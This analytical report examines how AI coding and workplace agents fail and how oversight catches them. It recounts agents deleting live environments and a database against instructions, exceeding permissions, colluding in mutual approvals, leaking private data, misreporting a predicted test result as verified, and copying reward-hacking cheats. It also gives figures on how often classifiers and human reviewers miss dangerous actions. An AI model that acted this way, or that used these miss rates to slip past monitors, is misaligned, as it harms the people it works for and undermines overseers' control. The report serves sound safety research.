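The number of accidents depends on how many tasks are run, how often permissions are too wide, and how often the engineer or agent then does something destructive. The misconfiguration explains only the second factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers do 10,000 maintenance tasks a year, that 1% of them run with overly wide permissions, and that an engineer does something destructive in one in 1,000 of those. That makes 0.1 accidents a year. If an agent is destructive in one in 200 instead, and its speed lets the team do four times as many tasks, there are two accidents a year. That is 20 times as many, even though the share of tasks with overly wide permissions is still 1%. Fixing the permissions would prevent nearly all of the accidents in both cases.

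It is hard to say whether Kiro's judgment was worse than an engineer's. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments because it can be quicker than finding a fault. Most would hesitate to do this to a service customers were using, but nobody outside Amazon knows what Kiro had been told about the environment. The Replit case is clearer, because a person told eleven times in capitals to leave things alone would be very unlikely to delete the database.

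Clayton, of Meta, correctly argued that a human could also have posted bad advice. The Verge responded that a human might have tested it further first. The agent also posted its answer before the engineer could review it.

Speed can matter because it leaves less time to intervene, as Yue found. But no report includes how long Kiro took to delete the environment or whether anyone was watching. At Meta, speed probably made little difference, because a person had to read the advice and carry it out.

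Older automation has caused much bigger outages. Soper and Gillum (2021) reported in *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* that an automated program at AWS set off failures in December 2021 that affected Netflix, Disney's theme parks and robot vacuums. This supports Amazon's point that an outage doesn't require a language model. But engineers can read and test a fixed program before they run it, whereas Kiro chose its action during the task. Because nobody can list Kiro's actions in advance, its permissions matter more.

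### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs, and news reports rarely include the total. One failure would be a rate of 0.1% if Kiro had made 1,000 changes to live AWS systems by the time of the outage, and 0.0001% if it had made a million. Amazon hasn't published how many changes Kiro had made, and comparing Kiro with engineers would require the same figures for their work.

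The number of harmful runs is uncertain too. AWS never published its internal report on the Kiro outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so the public might not have heard of the outage if employees had kept quiet. Internal records can also change. A document for an Amazon meeting about the outages on its shopping site in March 2026 listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them.

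Selective reporting can also make agents look worse than they are. The Financial Times probably wouldn't have covered the same outage if an engineer had caused it by hand, since it affected a cost-reporting tool in one region. Companies have reasons to hide incidents, and journalists have reasons to prefer those involving AI, so we can't tell whether public reports overstate or understate the risk compared with human work.

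Incident databases inherit these problems. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports of the Kiro outage, but at least three retell the Financial Times story and another is Amazon's reply. Its automatic classification gives the main cause as "AI", which Amazon disputes. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed it to make changes. Using counts of such entries to estimate how often agents cause accidents would mean treating contested judgments as facts.

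Companies could estimate the risk of outages much better from their own logs, even if they had no accidents to count. If each change an agent made had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the agent would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of making 3,000 changes without one. A clean record of that length would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was lower, at least for similar changes. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it hasn't released the figures needed to check this.

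## Do approval steps work? Permission prompts and release checks

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made approval from a colleague mandatory, but this helps only if the colleague notices the danger. The most detailed evidence on how often reviewers notice comes from Anthropic. It has studied what users of its coding agent approve, and it now lets software make most of those decisions.

### How common human checks are

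Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems already in use, at least in a pilot. Of the 60 builders who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

Of the 20 teams, 16 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatments. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and it chooses its own steps only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

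People also do much of the checking of agents' output. Of the 31 builders who answered a question about checking, 74% used human reviewers and 52% used another model; some used both. These figures include testing during development, so they don't show how many systems require a person to approve each result. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams rely on people partly because few tasks have a quick automatic test. Teams can run tests on a coding agent's work, but a mistake in an insurance request may not be noticed until the patient's approval is delayed.

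Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. The study ended in November 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer than they could then.

Large companies also report restrictions. In a September 2026 survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own. Earlier that year, 63% told KPMG that they required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year before.

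KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in presenting formal rules as normal. Its figures also don't show whether any software enforces these rules. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), from the previous quarter, covered senior leaders at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, who may not know what an agent's login allows it to do.

### What a 97% approval rate means

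Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. People who answer too many of these prompts can stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. That article reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

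A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

The careless user and the careful user have the same approval rate, even though the careless one approves nine dangerous actions and the careful one approves none. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

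Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably routine, but thinks many users click through them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its requests for individual actions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). They may also reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because they see a danger. Still, the 39% figure suggests that people read plans before approving them.

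The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% is also ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may make fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

The evidence that people find the prompts tiresome is better, because many users turn off some or all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

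### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from beginners, according to an Anthropic study from February 2026 reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

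Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request instead, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong.

Growing trust may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit a preference they already had (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reposted by the Greek Courier). People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

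Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly editing files that the user can restore. It is a poor defence against an action that takes a second and can't be undone, and it requires someone to be watching. Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't show what share of harmful actions people stopped in time.

### A model that answers the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software decides whether each action may go ahead.

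Reading or searching files never needs approval. Neither do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them in the project's saved history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again using step-by-step reasoning.

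The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to a person.

Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than requested.

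On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the full check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The fast stage alone would have had 8.5%, so the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also lets through more of the dangerous actions. On a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the fast stage missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%.

Later tests, some of them on improved versions of the check, produced different miss rates.

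| Test | Number of actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before improvements | Not published | 12% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% |

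The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that is not malicious but does too much, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up as permission for a drastic change. Conversations are often vague about consent, which is a good reason for Anthropic's shop design to accept approval of a merchant's changes only through a button outside the chat.

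Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the published rates, the full check would block about eight of them, let two through and raise 40 false alarms. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, but the agent would usually just have to try again. The same error rate would be much more of a nuisance if a person had to deal with every false alarm.

### People compared with the automatic check

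Anthropic also tested how well people answer the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected only 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. We can work out how often the two agreed from Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed.

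| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. The testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

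Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they were missing about five out of six even at the start. Many may not have understood what the commands would do. If so, fewer prompts or more breaks would help only a little.

The testers also had less reason to care than most users do, because they were working in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose. An engineer looking after a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic designed the study and benefits from the result. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the testers' lack of motivation would have to explain much of it for people to do better.

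The lower the catch rate, the more a harmful action must cost before an approval step is worth paying for. At the hypothetical refund desk, human approval paid for itself once a harmful action cost more than $320, assuming the employee stopped 90% of such actions. If the employee stopped only 13.6%, that threshold would rise to about $2,100.

Anthropic's data from real use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

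There is less evidence that auto mode helps against attacks from outside. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested 72 scenarios in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to prevent.

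OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, made a much bigger difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. That is a drop of about two-thirds, but the rate was still higher than with the Claude models. The test used July versions of both products and a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, and OpenAI has updated Auto-review since.

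Anthropic still advises having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment doesn't show that such review is pointless, because someone who knows the system and reviews one important change a day works under very different conditions from a tester on the fiftieth prompt. But nobody has published a comparable catch rate for that kind of review.

### Asking fewer questions

A sandbox confines an agent's commands to an isolated area, so the harness can run them without the user's approval and prompt the user only when the agent needs something outside the sandbox.

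If an agent runs 200 commands and 190 stay inside the sandbox, the user gets ten permission prompts instead of 200. Those ten matter most because they concern actions with effects outside the sandbox. Judging by the testers' results, people are more likely to spot a dangerous request among the first ten prompts than after the fiftieth.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. According to Anthropic, each new ability needs to be configured, and any task that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox suits an agent that rewrites a program and runs its tests, but it helps less when the agent has to update a live website, because the update itself could do the damage.

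When the output is a document or a decision, a company can ask people to review only some of the results. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses a day and the model has low confidence in 100 of them. If experts review those 100 and a random 5% of the other 900, they read 145 responses instead of 1,000. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the errors the model made with high confidence. If 1% of the high-confidence responses are wrong, one day's sample of 45 has only a 36% chance of including an error, but five days of samples have a 90% chance.

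### Deciding which results to release

Permission prompts require approval before an action happens, while release checks determine whether anyone may use a finished result. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) compared several release checks on two small scientific workflows, one that simulates epidemics and one that calculates averages and rankings from a published comparison of genetics software.

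Each workflow starts with a shared step and then splits into two branches that each produce one result. The researchers ran 60 test cases, so there were 120 results to deliver. They planted faults, such as a wrong number or an outdated file, that affected 55 of these results. Afterwards, a separate program checked every result against the correct answers.

The split makes it important to trace each result's ancestry, meaning the earlier steps and files that went into it. In the epidemic workflow, both branches take their parameters from the same file, so a wrong value in that file makes both results wrong even if every later step works. A fault in a step that belongs to only one branch doesn't affect the other result. A system that tracks ancestry can withhold only the results that a fault affects.

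The simplest designs ran every available check. One stopped the whole workflow at the first failure, and another stopped only the affected branch. A third design followed fixed rules. It repaired failures and ran the required checks, but ran optional checks only if a result came close to failing. Another design used the same rules and added an AI reviewer that had to approve each result.

Two other designs estimated the probability that a result was wrong and could order optional checks before deciding. One based its estimate only on evidence about the result itself, while the other also used the result's ancestry. After seeing the study's results, the researchers added two comparisons using the fixed rules, one with optional checks on every result and the other with optional checks on a random selection.

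| How the system decided | Correct results delivered, of 120 | Wrong results among those released | Cost per case, in the study's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks, stop everything at a failure | 48 | 0 of 48 | 13.0 |
| All checks, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 of 64 | 15.5 |
| Fixed rules, with or without an AI reviewer | 83 | 37 of 120 | 11.1 |
| Risk estimate without ancestry | 51 | 0 of 55 | 15.8 |
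| Risk estimate with ancestry | 100 | 0 of 106 | 19.7 |
| Fixed rules, optional checks on everything | 112 | 0 of 119 | 25.2 |
| Fixed rules, optional checks at random | 101 | 3 of 111 | 21.8 |

The costs exclude the AI reviewer's computing. The risk estimate with ancestry delivered 100 correct results, not 106, because the system later withdrew six correct ones.

The difference between 37 wrong results and none comes from the optional checks, not from tracing ancestry. The fixed rules called for an optional check only when a result came close enough to failing, and no result did, so no optional checks took place. With optional checks on every result, the same rules also released no wrong results.

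Including ancestry (information about earlier steps) in the risk estimate mainly helped the system release more correct results. The system released no wrong results with or without ancestry, but it delivered only about half as many correct ones without it. The whole difference came from the workflow based on published figures, where the system delivered 51 of 60 correct results with ancestry and 2 without. Without ancestry, the estimated risk stayed too high at points where no optional check was available, so the system withheld even results that had no fault. On the epidemic workflow, it delivered 49 correct results either way.

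The AI reviewer's failure to prevent any of the 37 wrong releases is weak evidence about AI reviewers in general. The system consulted the reviewer only when a result had no known problem, and instructed it to approve such results. It approved all 846 results it saw across three models and all the designs with a reviewer, including 132 that were wrong (44 for each model). Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer was designed so that it could not reject anything. Their conclusion that reliability came from the harness and not from the model is therefore partly a result of how the experiment was set up. Anthropic's classifier, which is also a model, can refuse an action and often does so correctly.

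It is also unclear whether the risk estimate picked the right results to check. With ancestry, it used 248 optional checks and released no wrong results, while random selection used 251 and released three. If the two methods were equally safe and the errors were independent, all three would come from random selection about 13% of the time. The researchers say their 60 cases can't settle the question.

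The risk estimate did need 31% fewer optional checks than checking everything. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the value of the results it withholds. The researchers set the cost of failing to deliver a correct result at 30 units and added 150 if the system released a wrong one instead. If *p* is the estimated probability that a result is wrong, releasing it is better than withholding it when

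180 × *p* < 30, so *p* < 1/6

The same prices let us compare whole designs. Checking everything cost 25.2 units per case and failed to deliver eight correct results across the 60 cases, which adds 4 units per case, for a total of 29.2. The risk estimate with ancestry cost 19.7 units per case and failed to deliver 20 correct results, which adds 10 units, for a total of 29.7. At the study's prices, the risk estimate was no better than checking everything. It would be better if checks were more expensive, for instance if each one needed an expert's time.

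All of these results depend on faults that the researchers invented and checks they designed to find them. The optional checks never raised a false alarm in development, but they probably would in a working laboratory. Even if future faults resemble the planted ones, zero errors in 106 releases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

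## How structured teams of agents fail

A release check covers one result at a time, but some failures appear only when several acceptable actions combine. For example, two agents can each make a payment that their company allows but together pay out too much. Structured teams are prone to this because each agent works within the limits of its own role and sees only part of the work.

### The 2025 catalogue

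Several studies of failing teams build on a catalogue that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the catalogue sorts failures into 14 types and covers 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks. A language model labelled the records. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the catalogue's three groups of failures. Some come from the design, as when an agent ignores its role or has no rule for when to stop. Others are breakdowns in coordination, as when one agent ignores another's message. In the rest, the team checks its work badly or not at all.

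Later models still make these mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to runs of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The most common failure for all three was needlessly repeating a step, which happened 36 times with Gemini and 86 times with GPT-OSS. Faulty checking appeared in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because any check that passes a wrong final answer counts as faulty. These runs came from a different system than Cemri and colleagues' records, so comparing the two can't show how much improvements in models have reduced each type of failure.

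The list of known failures has grown. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% belonged to types missing from the catalogue's 14. That figure is rough, because a closer look at 50 of the problems matched the broader classification in only 36 cases. The catalogue's percentages have also changed between revisions, as *Maat* (2026) warns. Some of the catalogue's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when agents belong to different owners and each keeps its own context, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).

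The catalogue mainly explains why teams fail at their tasks. It is less useful for understanding a customer-service team that answers every customer but breaks the company's rules.

### Thirteen risks, five of them tested

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and two universities, examines rules that a team of agents can break even when it finishes its work. It defines 13 risks, grouped into five families by what the agents are doing.

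| What the agents are doing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Making repeated decisions within their own limits | Permitted payments add up to more than a shared limit (tested). Two agents go easy on each other's requests. The same agents keep getting a scarce resource. |
| Reviewing and signing off | Reviewers believe a claim because a powerful person made it (tested). The final record leaves out an expert's objection. |
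| Passing on information | A tentative opinion turns into an approval (tested). Important evidence never reaches the agent that decides. Several reports with one source count as independent. |
| Delegating | Someone gets private information through an agent with wider access (tested). Nobody does a required check. An agent makes another role's decision or neglects its own duty. |
| Choosing who does a task | A confident agent gets work that needs another agent's expertise (tested). Agents exaggerate their abilities because confident offers win. |

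For each tested risk, the researchers built a small simulated workplace and ran it with ten models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. None came from Anthropic or Google. They did 1,158 runs in all, including those for some smaller supporting experiments.

| Test | Failure | Runs with the failure | Models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit | Permitted payments exceed the limit | 47 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
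| Powerful person's claim | The report wrongly blames a supplier | 24 of 120 | 6 of 10 |
| Tentative discount | The email to the customer misstates its approval | 38 of 150 | 10 of 10 |
| Delegated question | Private information reaches the requester | 70 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Choice of reviewer | The contract goes to a reviewer who can't see company policy | 149 of 240 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers deliberately created conditions in which a failure was likely, so these results are not estimates of how often real companies have such problems. Few companies have teams like this yet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few deliberately connect agents across departments.

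The test with the powerful person shows how a team's hierarchy can weaken its reviews. An outage had an internal cause, but someone blamed an outside supplier. When that person was a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and evaluation, the reviewer publicly blamed the supplier in 24 of 120 runs. When an intern made the same claim, the reviewer did so in two. Reviewers usually went wrong because they hadn't checked the relevant records. In the 42 runs where they opened none of them, all reached the wrong conclusion and 37 blamed the supplier. Reviewers blamed the supplier in only two of the other 438 runs.

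### When permitted payments add up

Suppose a shop limits compensation to $100 per customer per quarter and lets each agent pay up to $60. A customer complains to the support agent about a late delivery and gets $60. The customer then tells the retention agent that they are thinking of leaving and gets another $60. Both payments are within the agents' limits, but the customer has received $120. Unlike the error amplification in the Google and MIT study, this failure doesn't require either agent to make a mistake in its own part of the job.

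The shop could try to prevent this by lowering the local limits. If the agents don't share information, the shared limit is safe only when

highest payment per agent ≤ shared limit / number of agents

With two agents, each could pay at most $50, and with five, at most $20. In either case, no agent could pay $60 to a customer who deserved it and had received nothing before.

A shared payment record lets the agents keep their $60 limits. The retention agent can see the first payment and offer $40. But it has to check the record, know about the $100 limit and obey it, and EAIR's experiment suggests that agents often don't. In that experiment, five agents shared a $40 limit, and each could pay up to $20 without asking. The shared limit appeared only in a handbook that agents had to search for. Payments exceeded it in 48 runs, and in 33 of those, the agent that broke the limit already had the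 earlier total in its context. Only six had searched the policy, and only one acknowledged the limit. In one run, the customer had already received $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The next agent saw the $50 total and paid another $15.

So the main problem usually wasn't that one agent couldn't see what the others had paid. A single agent with the same incentives might also have overpaid if it hadn't read the handbook, but the researchers didn't test this.

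A central check in the payment software is more dependable. It approves a payment only if

earlier payments this quarter + new payment ≤ $100

It would refuse the second $60 and allow $40. As with the ticket limit in Anthropic's shop design, the software has to process simultaneous requests one at a time.

Ma and colleagues added a check like this and ran the workplace 20 more times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The total never exceeded the limit, whereas it had in two of six earlier runs with the same model. But sometimes, after the finance agent refused a request, another agent paid the customer on its own authority, so the refusal had no effect. Preventing this requires the shared record to include refusals as well as payments.

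In the simulation, checking the payment history took six minutes, and agents were supposed to close each case within six to ten minutes. Agents under more pressure checked less often and paid more, an average of $72 per customer instead of $63, but they didn't meet their time targets any more often. The researchers chose the six-minute figure, and real payment software can add up a few numbers in a fraction of a second. Only payments to the same customer have to wait for each other. The bigger problem arises when the shared record is unavailable, because the shop then has to delay compensation or risk paying too much.

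### Agents that approve each other's requests

Suppose a procurement agent approves 95% of the budget agent's requests but only 70% of similar requests from other departments, and the budget agent favours the procurement agent in the same way. Each request has the required approval, but the two agents no longer check each other independently. A 95% approval rate alone wouldn't prove favouritism, because if both agents approved 95% of everyone's requests, the problem would be lax review. To detect favouritism, a company has to compare how an agent treats different requesters.

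EAIR defines this risk but doesn't test it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a similar risk in pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading its partner's full record of doing it, but the messages between them were too short to hold that record. The agents were therefore required to reject all work, although accepting it usually earned a reward. Many pairs began to accept each other's work. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models, then changed one condition at a time.

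| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted. Replacing one agent when the reward ended seems to have solved the problem, but only because the new agent always refused. The original agent still accepted 56% to 99% of the time.

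The most direct solution was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the agents could send complete records, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, so they had evidently not learned to approve everything. Cahyono considers their first acceptances a reasonable response to an impossible rule, but it is harder to justify that they continued after the reward ended. The experiment doesn't show favouritism either, because each agent had only one partner. A company that finds two agents approving each other's work too readily should still check whether its rules are workable before it blames the agents, and it should also clear both agents' memories.

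Software can make mutual approval harder by choosing the reviewer. If ten agents can review requests and the software picks one of the other nine at random each time, two particular agents have a 1 in 81 chance of reviewing each other's next requests. A fixed spending limit that no reviewer can waive would reduce the damage further. However, a randomly chosen reviewer may be too busy to respond quickly or may know little about the subject. Neither study tested this arrangement.

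### Authority that grows with delegation

An employee called Alex is allowed to see only six facts about a project, including its owner and its public budget status. Alex's assistant can't open the project's full record, so it asks the finance agent, which can. If the finance agent uses everything it can access to answer, Alex gains some of that access, although nobody decided to grant it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

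The answer should contain only facts that the finance agent can read and Alex is allowed to see. In one of EAIR's runs, the answer included four other facts, among them a sealed bid of $2,437,910. Across 90 runs with questions about staff, finance and security, specialist agents disclosed private information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70.

The specialists could ask who was behind a request and what that person was allowed to see. They asked questions in six runs, but never about either of these. In the 30 runs about staff, they never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21. They seem to have decided what to share by how sensitive it sounded, without checking what the requester was allowed to see.

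Ma and colleagues changed the software so that each delegated request had to include the requester's identity and a list of the facts that person may see. The software takes both from the company's records, so the assistant can't invent them, and rejects any request that lacks them. In 20 new runs, no private information reached the requester and the assistant always gave an answer, though by a lenient measure that counted any answer with a relevant keyword. In one run, the software rejected three requests, and Alex learned only that the budget allocation was pending.

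This repair still depends partly on the finance agent following its instruction to respect the list, because it can read the whole record. Giving it only the six permitted facts would be safer. Either version adds a quick lookup to each handoff, and sometimes a retry. The longest delay comes when Alex has a good reason to see a seventh fact and someone has to approve it.

All the repair tests used GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had tested that model without repairs only in the payment workplace, so we don't know how often it would have failed without them in the other workplaces.

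### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Suppose a company has a rule that every contract must be checked against its data policy. The procurement agent approves a contract and leaves the check to the legal agent. The legal agent treats any contract from procurement as having already passed, so it approves the contract too. The finance agent sees two approvals and adds a third. The contract now has three approvals, but no agent has checked it against the policy.

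Requiring more agents to sign off on a contract can let more faults through. Suppose an agent finds 90% of the faults in the contracts it checks. One agent that checks every contract misses 10% of faults. If three agents each check only 30% of contracts because they rely on the others, each finds 27% of faults. If their results are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.73³, or about 39%.

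Reid and colleagues describe a real example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

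A similar mistake appears in a record from Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, which Ma and colleagues re-examined. One agent couldn't run a test because software was missing, so it described the output it expected. The planning agent treated this prediction as a real result and declared the software fix verified.

EAIR's contract workplace is close to a case where nobody is responsible for a check, though EAIR doesn't test that case itself. An orchestrator had 12 hours to get a contract reviewed by one of three agents. Only the legal agent could open the company's policies, but it said it would need several days. The orchestrator chose a different agent in 149 of 240 runs. The choice mattered because the legal agent found the contract's most important fault in 84% of its reviews, compared with 35% for the general analyst. The summary form had no space for the reviewer's identity, and the approving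 agent was told who had reviewed the contract in only nine runs.

Later steps prevented most of the possible damage, and only six contracts reached approval without a warning. A more relaxed deadline reduced the wrong choices from 23 of 30 to 6 of 30.

The remedy is to give each check one owner and withhold the signature until there is evidence that the owner did the check. Ma and colleagues' repair required evidence of a legal review that covered the specific contract and every important topic. None of the next 20 contracts was signed, but all 20 had planted faults, so a system that rejected every contract would have scored just as well. The repair could also slow work considerably, since a company that insists on a legal review may wait days for it.

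### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other's finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

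When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' programs and the result of an automatic check. Once the file showed a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that invites cheating makes a cheat more likely to appear in the file. Vaid avoided this weakness in other experiments by planting the cheat. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the file contained no cheat and 86% when it contained one accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%.

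Besides teamwork, another cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept programs that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it for agents in teams with an empty file, only 4 of 68 did. Companies that want honest work should therefore be careful how they describe success, even to a single agent.

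Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. Most agents still copied a cheat that the file marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Vaid concludes that rejection "offers little protection", which may be slightly too negative because 34% is well below 94%, though the figures come from different experiments. The 34% rate is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

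A likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Even if a reviewing agent catches nearly every cheat, the rest of the team can learn from the ones it catches. Keeping rejected work out of files that other agents read might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the file marked it "accepted". A system should therefore let agents report a faulty test before it accepts anyone's work.

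Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work had an "accepted" label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so whether cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task.

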